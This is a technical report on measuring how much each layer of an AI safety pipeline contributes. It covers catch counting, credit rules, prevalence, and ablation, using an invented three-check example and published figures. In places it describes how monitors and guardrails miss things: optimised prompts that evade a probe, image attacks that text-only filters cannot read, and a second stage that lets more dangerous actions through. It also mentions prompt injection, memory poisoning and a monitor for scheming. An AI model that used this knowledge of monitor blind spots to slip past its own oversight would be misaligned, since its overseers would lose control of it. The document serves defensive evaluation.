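# Measuring what each layer of a safety pipeline contributes: catch counts, ablation and their alternatives

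## Layered safety checks and what one layer adds

A layered safety pipeline is a series of checks placed around an AI system to stop it from doing harm. Each check examines an input, an output or an action the system is about to take, and can block that item, flag it or pass it on for closer examination. Some checks are fixed rules, such as a list of permitted commands. Others are classifiers (models trained to sort items into harmful and harmless) or LLM judges (large language models that apply written criteria and return a verdict). Human reviewers usually come last, because their time costs the most. In this report, *layer* and *check* both mean one such component, while *pipeline* and *stack* both mean the full set, including the rules that fix the order of the checks and combine their verdicts.

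Layered safety checks come from computer security, where practitioners call the approach defence in depth. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states the usual doctrine for agents (models that call tools and take actions), which is that no single layer is enough, so operators need several independent controls that cover one another's failures. The survey's minimal stack runs from a safety-trained model with filtered tool outputs, through sandboxes and access controls, to full logging and mandatory human review of irreversible actions. These controls add expense, delay or wrongly blocked work, so operators have reason to ask what each one adds, which the doctrine does not specify. The layers are also often not independent. Mell, Shook and Harang (2017) point out in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures* that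 an attacker who exploits a weakness on one host can probably exploit the same weakness on the next.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines rules, a classifier, an LLM judge and a human in one pipeline. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which software handles most of the approvals that users otherwise give by hand. Rules first let through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, as well as edits to files inside the user's project. Everything else, including shell commands and web fetches, goes to a language model that works in two stages. Stage 1 is a fast filter that returns a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. Stage 2 runs only on what stage 1 flags, and it uses the same transcript but reasons step by step before deciding. If stage 2 also blocks the action, the agent receives a denial with the reason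 and may try something safer. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The pipeline is meant to stop actions like one recorded in Anthropic's incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches in a code repository, and the agent listed the remote branches, matched a pattern and issued a delete command. No allow rule covers that command, so in auto mode it would reach the classifier, which should block it because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

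OpenAI's stack for cybersecurity requests is similarly layered. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may go on to automated review and, in certain cases, human review. The first classifier blocks nothing itself and only controls what reaches the second model, so a harmful request that it sorts under another topic never reaches the model that could have blocked it.

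### How the checks connect

In the simplest arrangement, every check runs on every item, and the pipeline combines the results, usually by blocking any item that at least one check flags. The operator then has a complete record of each check's result for each item.

A gated pipeline runs its checks in order and stops at the first block. Later checks don't run on items that an earlier check blocked, so their records cover only the items that reached them. The pipeline blocks the same items as it would if every check ran on every item, provided that each check's verdicts would be the same in both cases.

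In a routed pipeline, an earlier layer determines which items reach a later one, typically those that look suspicious or that the earlier layer cannot settle. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a routed pipeline called GuardChain, which consists of a pattern-matching filter, a small classifier that runs on a CPU, and a larger model that runs on a GPU. Each stage returns "block", "allow" or "escalate", and only escalated prompts move on, so the larger model sees only prompts that the small classifier cannot resolve with confidence. Routing can change the pipeline's final decisions as well as what is recorded about each layer, because an item that an earlier stage allows goes through even if a later stage would have blocked it.

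In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) sorted 19 layered defences against prompt injection, the practice of planting instructions in text that a model will read. They coded seven as routed, three as gated, and six as arrangements in which every stage receives all the inputs of the kind it handles. The other three were published without a description of the arrangement. The sample is small and comes from literature searches, so the proportions are rough, but routing is clearly not rare.

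Routing also changes the mix of cases that a layer receives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, through BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group. Its early stages sent 7,453 prompts to a classifier near the end, and 96.82% of those were malicious, compared with about 30% of the rest. A classifier that labelled every prompt malicious would be right nearly 97% of the time in that position, so a classifier's accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what it can contribute there.

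Real pipelines mix these arrangements. Claude Code's allow rules determine which actions reach the classifier, and stage 1 determines which reach stage 2. In auto mode, Anthropic suspends users' allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

### Preventing harm and detecting it

The checks described so far detect harmful requests or actions that already exist. Other safeguards make these less likely to arise. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they write instructions that define the limits of an agent's authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack with both kinds of layer. It uses trained refusals for prevention, and classifiers around the model and later offline analysis for detection.

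Testing a model alone measures something different from testing the full product. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its jailbreak tests run on the model without the production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of the stack. The refusal rate in such a test is therefore not the share of attacks that would fail against the finished product.

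*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) scores separately whether the model went along with an attack and whether the surrounding agent software carried it out. In one combination of model and agent, the model complied every time, but none of the attacks was carried out. An evaluator who tested only the model would have concluded that the set-up had no defence, while looking only at executed actions would not have shown how much depended on the agent software.

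Prevention is hard to count because a harmful case that never arises leaves no record. It also leaves fewer cases for later layers to detect, which lowers their catch counts. OpenAI's stated goal is for future models to be so well aligned that its misalignment monitors never trigger. The monitors' catch count would then be zero whether or not they still worked.

Some layers both detect attacks and offer some protection against them. Claude Code, for example, has a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. When the probe finds such text, it lets the text through but adds a warning to what the agent reads. The warning protects only if it changes what the agent does next, and counting warnings does not measure how often that happens.

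### The basic terms

The running example is an invented pipeline with made-up numbers. Its three checks are, in order, a set of rules (A), a classifier (B) and an LLM judge (C). The pipeline blocks an input if any check flags it. It receives 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless inputs, and the table shows which checks would flag them if every check saw every input.

| Inputs | Checks that would flag them | Number |
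|---|---|---:|
| Harmful | A only | 60 |
| Harmful | B only | 10 |
| Harmful | C only | 40 |
| Harmful | A and B | 40 |
| Harmful | A and C | 50 |
| Harmful | B and C | 400 |
| Harmful | A, B and C | 300 |
| Harmful | none | 100 |
| Harmless | A only | 40 |
| Harmless | B only | 850 |
| Harmless | C only | 150 |
| Harmless | two or more checks | 60 |
| Harmless | none | 98,900 |

A *catch* is a harmful case that a layer flags. A *leak* is a harmful case that gets past the whole pipeline. Here at least one check catches 900 of the harmful inputs, and 100 leak. A *false block* is a harmless case that the pipeline stops. The 1,100 false blocks are only 1.1% of the harmless traffic, but they make up more than half of the 2,000 inputs the pipeline blocks.

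A layer's *solo catch rate* is the share of harmful cases it catches when it runs alone on all of them. A catches 450 of the 1,000 (45%), B 750 (75%) and C 790 (79%). These catches total 1,990, more than twice the number the pipeline stops, because most harmful cases would set off several checks. Dividing credit for a case among the checks that catch it is a separate problem.

A *unique catch* is a harmful case that one layer catches and every other layer misses. Layer A has 60, C has 40 and B has 10. This is almost the reverse of their ranking by solo catch rate. The crude rules catch the least on their own, but more of what they catch would otherwise get through.

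The *marginal contribution* of a layer is the change in the pipeline's result from adding that layer to a stated set of other layers. B contributes 750 catches on its own and 410 when added to A. It contributes only 50 when added to C, because C already catches most of what B does, and when added to A and C together it contributes its 10 unique catches. B returns the same verdicts on the same inputs in all four calculations.

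### What the answer depends on

Tests of commercial products also show that what a layer adds depends on the other layers. Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (2014), collected spam emails whose links installed malware on a victim's computer. They kept each attack's email, web addresses, network traffic and malware file together, so they could use the same attack to test products that read different data. They grouped the attacks into 36 clusters and counted a cluster as detected only if a product raised an alert on every attack in it. The best antivirus program detected 29 clusters, and the best list of disreputable web domains detected 22. Together they detected 33, so the domain list added 4 clusters to the antivirus program's total.

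Boggs and colleagues then asked what a buyer who already had both should add. Snort, which inspects network traffic, detected 27 clusters alone but only 2 of the 3 that both products had missed. The spam filter SpamAssassin detected 31 alone and all 3 of the missed clusters. With only 36 clusters of mass-mailed spam in the test, a difference of one cluster is weak grounds for choosing between them. Snort's drop from 27 to 2 is large enough to matter, though, and testing Snort alone could not have revealed it. *ALDR* (2011) had already warned that a product that tests well alone may be completely redundant beside the ones an organisation owns, and proposed scoring the whole set by the share of attacks that at least one product detects.

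*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares human review with an AI classifier. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier caught 800 that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier missed, so these are the catches each layer adds to the other. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so a developer guarding a live system might refuse more of the commands than the testers did.

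How much a layer catches also depends on the traffic it receives. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who saw only the few actions a classifier had escalated might do much better than 13.6%, but the study did not test this.

What a check adds also depends on the mix of attacks. If the 60 harmful inputs that only A catches in the invented pipeline are all copies of one old attack, and attackers stop using it, what A adds to the other two checks falls from 60 catches to zero without any change to the rules. The effect of the checks also depends on the model behind them. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which attacks LLM agents running simulated control rooms, the same stack of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points with one model and raised it by 9.8 points with another.

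Finally, a contribution is a change in some particular outcome. If any flag leads to a block, and the checks do not influence one another, an extra check can never reduce the number of catches or the number of false blocks. A check with the power to release what an earlier one flagged can reduce both, and stage 2 in Claude Code does. Anthropic measured the pipeline with stage 1 alone and with both stages:

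| Outcome | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data thefts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 makes the pipeline miss more of the actions it should block. The first of the two miss rates comes from only 52 actions, so the difference there is about five cases, though the miss rate also rises on the larger synthetic set. But stage 2 removes about 95% of false blocks, and without it auto mode would stop roughly one harmless action in twelve. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

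In the invented pipeline, adding check B to A and C stops 10 more harmful inputs out of 1,000 on this traffic, and 850 more harmless ones out of 100,000. B's 75% catch rate for harmful inputs is accurate but is little help in deciding whether to keep it.

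## Counting what each layer catches

A layer that blocks an input can also record the block, and operators usually start from that record because keeping it takes almost no effort. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service, for example, checks the inputs and outputs of AI applications. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists the service's counters, which cover requests handled, the time each took, errors, requests turned away because of load, the amount of text, and requests in which a guardrail intervened. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch*, operators can split the interventions by type of policy.

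An intervention is a catch only if the input was harmful. The service counts every intervention, so someone has to label the cases before an operator can tell which were catches.

### What a counter has to record

To compare layers, an operator needs one record per layer for each item. Each record should hold an identifier for the item, the layer's version, whether the layer ran, its verdict, the time, and the pipeline's final action. "Did not run" must be recorded separately from "ran and found nothing", or a late check in a gated pipeline will appear to have passed everything that earlier checks blocked. The identifier lets the operator match the layers' verdicts on the same item. Without it, the operator of the invented pipeline would have three totals (450, 750 and 790) and could conclude only that the checks together caught between 790 and all 1,000 of the harmful inputs.

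Catch counts also depend on the unit counted. The spam experiment by Boggs and colleagues produced 1,463 infected virtual machines, which traced back to 730 different emails, 576 different program files and 36 clusters of similar attacks. A product that recognised only the biggest cluster could catch a large share of the machines but only one of the 36 clusters. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five pieces of content, while removing the same post on Instagram counts as one.

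Counts also depend on when the scans take place. The products that Boggs and colleagues tested detected an average of 11.3 of the 36 clusters on first scan. The average rose to 27.3 as the researchers rescanned the same material over the following weeks and vendors updated their products. A tally of catches from the later scans would have included many attacks that had already infected a machine.

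The operator must also decide which verdicts count as catches. Some layers can refer a case to a human, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that counting these referrals as catches reversed five of its conclusions.

### Three ways to credit a catch

When several checks flag the same harmful input, the operator needs a rule for who gets the credit. Any-flag counting credits every check that flags the case. First-catch counting credits only the earliest check in the order, and last-catch counting only the latest. Applied to the invented pipeline, where the order is A, B, C, the rules give these results:

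| Check | Any-flag | First-catch | Last-catch | Unique catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (rules) | 450 | 450 | 60 | 60 |
| B (classifier) | 750 | 410 | 50 | 10 |
| C (LLM judge) | 790 | 40 | 790 | 40 |
| Total | 1,990 | 900 | 900 | 110 |

The checks rank in a different order in every column. C ranks first under any-flag and last-catch counting but last under first-catch counting, even though its verdicts are the same throughout.

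Any-flag counting favours redundant layers. Of B's 750 credits, 740 are for inputs that A or C also flags. This rule also requires every check to run on every item, or the records will be incomplete.

First-catch counting, which a gated pipeline records by default, favours early layers. A gets credit for all 450 of its catches, including the 390 that B or C would have stopped anyway. C gets credit only for the 40 of its catches that A and B missed. If the operator reversed the order of the checks, C would get credit for 790, B for 50 and A for 60, which are the last-catch figures for the original order.

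Last-catch counting favours late layers, and it can happen by accident. If each check writes its name to the same "blocked by" field in the log, the last check to flag an input overwrites any earlier names.

The first-catch count measures what each check adds to the checks before it, so B's 410 is the number of cases that B caught and A missed. This figure equals a check's unique catches only for the last check in the order. A's 450 is therefore a poor estimate of what would leak without A, while C's 40 is a correct estimate for C, provided that the checks do not influence one another. All three counting rules credit each check with at least its unique catches, so none of the rules can understate what the other checks would miss. Splitting the credit for each case equally among the checks that flagged it removes the effect of order, but the resulting shares are not unique catches either.

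Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a real count of this kind. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming, which leaves 254 outside the three categories. Anthropic says it identified the material in the classifier's reports by machine learning "rather than hash comparison". If the classifier is credited only when hash matching found nothing, 2,018 is a reasonable measure of the reports it adds to hash matching. The classifier might have recognised many of the images behind the 12,614 hash-matching reports, so that figure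 does not measure what hash matching adds to the classifier.

First-catch counting also distorts the split between a guardrail and the model behind it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) put a text classifier called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent them disguised harmful requests, 100 at a time. When WildGuard blocked a prompt, the system returned a fixed refusal message and the model never received the prompt. The researchers searched for that exact message to count WildGuard's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts, and the models refused another 34 to 44.

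The researchers then let WildGuard read the plain request behind each disguise, which no real operator could do. It blocked 98 of every 100 prompts, and the models' own refusals fell to about one. Refusals fell because almost no harmful prompts reached the models, which were as cautious as before. The first-catch figures alone don't show how many of the 98 the models would have refused by themselves.

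### Why counts move when the layer has not changed

Prevention can lower the counts of later layers. Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline adds a warning to the sign-up page, and half of each kind of harmful input stops arriving. Leaks fall from 100 to 50, and the first-catch counts fall to 225, 205 and 20. The warning has no catch count, although it prevents more leaks than the unique catches of either B or C. Meta's figures similarly leave out posts and fake accounts that the company blocks at creation. Meta says that including them would raise the numbers, probably by millions a day.

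More attacks mean more catches, even if detection stays the same. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once the company detects the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the count rises sharply because the spam was plentiful and crude. A count can also rise while the problem gets worse. Meta (2026) reports acting on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily active people rose from about 4% to 5%. The estimates are rounded, but someone who saw only the enforcement counts would think the fourth quarter was better.

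Attackers who adapt can instead lower a layer's count. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On ordinary prompts, the probe scored 0.93 at separating harmful from harmless, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the prompts that the researchers had optimised to get past it. Under such an attack, its catch count would be zero, the same as if nobody were attacking.

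The count also includes blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. In another test, Zhang and colleagues wrote harmful requests as images and put a guardrail that can read images in front of Qwen3-VL-8B. The guardrail blocked 99 of 100 attacks, but only 6 had succeeded without it, because the model refused most of them unaided. The same guardrail in front of Pixtral-12B, a model that usually complied, cut the success rate from 60% to 2%. An operator who saw only the block count on Qwen could not have known whether the guardrail was stopping many attacks that would have succeeded or only a few.

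A layer's raw count includes its false blocks unless someone checks the count against labels. In the invented pipeline, B flags 750 harmful inputs and at least 850 harmless ones, so its raw count is at least 1,600. C's is between 940 and 1,000, and A's is between 490 and 550. B therefore has the largest count despite having the fewest unique catches, and more than half of its flags are mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. If precision there means the share of actions that were correct, about one action in eleven or twelve was wrong, and a raw count would include each of those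 as a success.

Some catches come too late to prevent harm. Meta notes that its count doesn't reflect how long a post stayed up or how many people saw it before removal. If an agent deletes files or sends money, an alert after the action may help the investigation without preventing the damage.

These faults become more serious when managers reward teams for catches. Under first-catch counting, B's team could ask to move B ahead of A. B's count would rise from 410 to 750 and A's would fall from 450 to 110, while the pipeline stopped the same inputs. The team could also lower the score at which B flags an input. Suppose B then flags 30 more harmful inputs, all of which C already catches, and 2,000 more harmless ones that no other check flags. B's raw tally rises by 2,030, but the pipeline still catches 900 harmful inputs, and its false blocks rise from 1,100 to 3,100.

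### Proactive detection and prevalence

The counters do not record harmful inputs that get past every check. The three checks in the invented pipeline would have the same counts if 10,000 harmful inputs had got through instead of 100. Social media companies faced this problem long before AI laboratories did, and Meta's reports show how a percentage calculated only from catches can be mistaken for a detection rate.

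Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the measure as the amount of content the company found and acted on before any user reported it, divided by all the content it acted on. If software finds 97 of 1,000 violating posts, users report 3, and 900 go unnoticed, the proactive rate is 97%, although 90% of the violations stay up. If users then become discouraged and report only one post, the rate rises to 99%.

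In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, answered press coverage of leaked internal documents that questioned how well the company dealt with hate speech. He wrote that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% when reporting began to over 97%, but conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that a better measure was prevalence, the percentage of content views that are of violating content. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, or 5 in every 10,000, down by almost half from three quarters earlier.

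The 97% shows that Facebook had come to rely much less on its users to find the hate speech it removed, but not how much hate speech remained. Prevalence indicates how much remained because it comes from labelled samples of what people saw, which makes it a form of audit of the traffic that got through. It also gives more weight to posts that more people viewed. But it reflects the combined effect of everything the company does, including reducing the reach of posts it leaves up, and it cannot be split into contributions from each layer. Rosen credited a significant part of the fall in prevalence to better AI systems, which may be right, but neither figure establishes it.

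In early 2025, the amount of content Meta acted on and the proactive share both fell across a range of policy areas, but by Meta's account prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Meta had switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence that others needed before removing a post, and in some cases required several layers of review. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States halved. Prevalence rose slightly for bullying on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and more for violent and graphic content, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent and graphic content to its effort to reduce mistakes.

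So a large share of the removals may have done little to reduce harm, at least by this measure. The evidence is weaker than a controlled test, since Meta changed several things at once and was reporting on its own decision. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta had also rewritten its hate-speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and posts that the rules allow don't count toward the prevalence of violations.

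Measured prevalence can also change because the labelling of samples changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in measured violent content on Facebook to better training of labellers. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

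An average over all views can miss harm that falls on a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report that found 1,800 threatening comments before Meta cut back its proactive enforcement and 7,600 afterwards, some of them calling for lawmakers to be killed. These counts also depend on how many comments people posted in each period. Still, an increase that large in comments aimed at a few public figures could easily go unnoticed in an average over billions of views.

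Meta does not always publish the two measures together. The same *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but gives no estimate of how many scam ads people saw. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so the number it missed could be small or very large.

### Counts from AI laboratories

AI companies now publish similar totals. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million.

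The latest total is nearly eight times the one before it. More customers, more abuse, automated sign-ups, a new detector or a lower threshold could each have contributed, and the total does not separate them. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, so the total includes users who are not dangerous. The total measures how much enforcement took place, but judging how well the detectors work would also require knowing how many abusive accounts remained and which layer led to each ban.

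Appeals give a limited view of false blocks. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4%. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that a different mix of people appealed, or that reviewers became more lenient. The overturned bans were only 0.4% of all bans in 2026, but this is not the error rate either, because many people who lose an account wrongly will open another one or give up instead of appealing.

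OpenAI has published counts from a monitor that reviews the work of coding agents inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. This could mean that no such misalignment occurred or that the monitor missed it.

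OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with reports that employees made through other channels. The monitor had flagged every session the employees reported, along with incidents they had not reported. This is better evidence than the alert count, because the reports could have revealed sessions the monitor missed. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports, and the comparison leaves out anything that both the employees and the monitor missed.

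### What counters do well

Counters can reveal a layer that has stopped working. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false entries in the information an agent stores for later use. When the researchers wrapped four defences around one another, a component that reorders search results lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. The fault caused a crash, so they found and fixed it before the runs they reported. They warn that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result. Counting how many stored entries each defence examined would expose such a failure.

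Meta's counts have revealed faults in live systems. In early 2025 a bug reduced the amount of organised-hate content that Facebook acted on, and late that year another bug briefly more than doubled false positives. To detect such faults, an operator should log how often a layer runs as well as how often it flags something. Amazon's counters don't include requests rejected under load as either invocations or errors, but comparing the guardrail's invocations with the application's total requests would reveal the difference. If a layer runs but never flags anything, the operator can occasionally send it a known harmful input to check whether it still responds.

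Separate counts can also show that attackers have changed their methods. In one of the image tests by Zhang and colleagues, a pipeline with a guardrail that reads images refused all 100 harmful requests, and a pipeline with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The first guardrail produced 99 of its pipeline's refusals, but the text-only guardrail produced none, and the model made all 91 by itself. In further tests, two text-only classifiers also let through all 200 harmless image requests, which showed that they could not process images at all, rather than that they judged them badly. An operator who recorded only total refusals might not notice that the guardrail was catching nothing until someone replaced the model with a less cautious one.

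A plain count is the right measure for planning human review, and it should include false blocks because they also take reviewers' time. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 2,000 inputs that the invented pipeline blocks, the work would take 100 hours. The operator should count inputs rather than flags, since the three checks raise at least 3,150 flags on those 2,000 inputs. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals average about 2,200 a day, and OpenAI's 1,000 alerts average about 200 a month. These numbers are a poor measure of how much harm either company prevented, but a manager needs them to decide how many reviewers to hire.

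## Switching a layer off on a fixed test set

Ablation shows what would get through without a layer by removing it and rerunning a fixed set of test cases, so that only the layer changes between runs. The method is common. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sampled 19 layered defences, and in 16 of them contributions were measured by removing or isolating components. Ablation has five steps.

1. Collect harmful and harmless cases, label them, and freeze the set.
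2. Run the full pipeline on every case and record whether it stopped the case.
3. Remove one layer. Keep the other layers, their thresholds, their order and the model behind them as they were.
4. Run the same cases again.
5. Match the two runs case by case.

Freezing the test set prevents anyone from adjusting the cases to suit the results. For *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) committed 17 attack probes and a hash of the file to version control before the first run, so that any later edit would show.

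Matching the two runs case by case sorts the inputs into four groups. With or without check B, the invented pipeline stops 890 harmful inputs and misses 100. It stops another 10 only when B is present. The fourth group, inputs stopped only when B is absent, is always empty in a pipeline of this kind, but in others it may not be. There, a layer might stop 30 inputs that the pipeline would otherwise miss and let through 20 that it would otherwise stop. That layer changes the total by 10, as B does, and only the case-by-case comparison shows the difference.

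The harmless cases matter as much as the attacks, because removing B also avoids 850 false blocks, which a test set of only attacks would not have shown. The drive-by download study by Boggs and colleagues had this gap, since it measured detections and left false positives to future work.

Ablation also works for preventive layers, which produce no catches to count, because it compares outcomes with and without the layer. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, with the same model on the API without a system prompt. It reports that the instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. But the comparison removes the whole prompt, so other parts of it could have contributed to the improvement.

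### Which layers to switch off

Researchers use four designs, and each answers a different question.

| Design | Runs needed for n layers | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | What would leak if this layer went and the rest stayed? |
| Each layer alone | n + 1 | What would this layer achieve with no others? |
| Cumulative addition | n + 1 | What does each layer add to those before it, in this order? |
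| All combinations | 2ⁿ | How does each layer's contribution depend on the others? |

The invented pipeline is small enough to try every combination:

| Checks switched on | Harmful inputs stopped | Leaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | 450 | 550 |
| B | 750 | 250 |
| C | 790 | 210 |
| A and B | 860 | 140 |
| A and C | 890 | 110 |
| B and C | 840 | 160 |
| A, B and C | 900 | 100 |

Leave-one-out compares the last row with each of the three rows above it and gives each layer's unique catches: 60 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C. Cumulative addition in the order A, B, C gives the first-catch counts of 450, 410 and 40.

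Removing B loses 10 catches, removing C loses 40, and removing both loses 450. The other 400 are harmful inputs that B and C both catch and A misses. Removing only one of the two layers doesn't reveal them, because the remaining layer still stops them. An operator who looked only at the single removals might therefore conclude that both layers are dispensable and expect about 50 more leaks without them. Once B is gone, dropping C loses 440 catches instead of 40. Leave-one-out results therefore support removing one layer, and the operator has to repeat the test before removing a second.

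The three leave-one-out figures add up to only 110 of the 900 catches. The other 790 can't be credited to any single check, so dividing them among the layers requires a rule such as the Shapley value, which averages each layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could be added.

Maiorano's experiment appears to contain the same kind of hidden redundancy. It ran an attack scanner against four small servers that imitated an LLM application, and counted the vulnerabilities found in five categories. The first server had no defences. The second had a filter that refused known attack phrases. The third had only budget controls, which capped response length, allowed a single model and limited each address to five requests a second. The fourth combined the filter and the budget controls, and added authentication for tools and a scrubber for credentials. The counts were 40, 25, 6 and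 0. The phrase filter and the budget controls each removed all 12 jailbreak findings on their own. Taking either one out of the full stack would probably have left the jailbreak count at zero, so a leave-one-out test would have shown no contribution from either.

Testing all combinations would reveal such overlaps, but each added layer doubles the number of runs. *NRT-Bench* has ten optional guardrail layers, which give 1,024 combinations. Its safety adviser has four levels of authority, which raises the total to 4,096, though dependencies between the layers rule some out. Removing each layer singly and then each pair takes only 56 configurations for ten layers, including the full pipeline. This would find the overlap between B and C, but it would miss cases that any one of three layers can catch, because removing two still leaves the third.

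Cumulative addition suits a developer who has already settled on the first layers. *MAS-Guard* (2026) protects groups of cooperating agents, and its evaluation started with guards on the individual agents. Adding checks on the topics of the messages between agents lowered the overall attack success rate from 7.8% to 5.1%. The effect was larger on some benchmarks, including ACIArena, where the rate fell from 23.8% to 12.0%. These figures measure how much the message checks add when the individual guards are already in place, but not how much the guards would add if the message checks came first.

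Some designs save effort by testing each layer only against the threat it was built for. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a "marginal contribution matrix", with a row for each safety layer and a column for each safety outcome, but it would run each ablation only on the scenarios relevant to the missing layer. The full set of ablations remains future work. Maiorano's results suggest a risk in that plan. The budget controls removed all nine findings of leaked sensitive information, although the credential scrubber was designed for that threat. A test that removed the scrubber and ran only its own scenarios could have recorded no effect, without showing that the budget controls were responsible.

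### Replaying verdicts or running the pipeline again

If every check has examined every input once, the operator of the invented pipeline can fill in the table of combinations from three lists of verdicts instead of eight runs, because a combination catches the inputs that at least one of its checks flagged.

Boggs and Stolfo built this calculation into a metric in their 2011 paper *ALDR*. If Dᵢ is the set of attacks that product i detects and N is the total number of attacks, the score of a set of products S is

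ALDR(S) = |⋃ Dᵢ| / N, taken over the products i in S.

The benefit of adding product j is the score with j minus the score without it. In the invented pipeline, A and C together score 0.89 and all three checks score 0.90, so B adds 0.01. The metric can be calculated from existing product tests if the testers keep the verdict on each attack, not just the overall detection rate.

For the 2014 study, Boggs and colleagues tested more than 40 products and stored the verdicts, so they could compute the coverage of any set without running over a trillion combinations one at a time. On average, the detections of two products overlapped slightly more than chance would predict from their separate rates, though some pairs overlapped less. The researchers also treated people as a layer. They took one malicious email from each of the 36 attack clusters, replaced its link with a harmless one, and sent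 it to ten people. Seventeen of the 360 recipients clicked. Nobody clicked on the emails from 23 clusters, including one of the three that the best antivirus program and the best domain list had both missed.

Replaying recorded verdicts gives the same result as a new run only if four conditions hold. Every layer must have run on every case, which rules out the ordinary logs of a gated pipeline. A layer's verdict must not depend on the other layers, and removing the layer must not change what happens next. The verdicts must also date from the time of the attack, because the security products often missed an attack at first and caught it on a later scan, on average 5.7 days after the attack.

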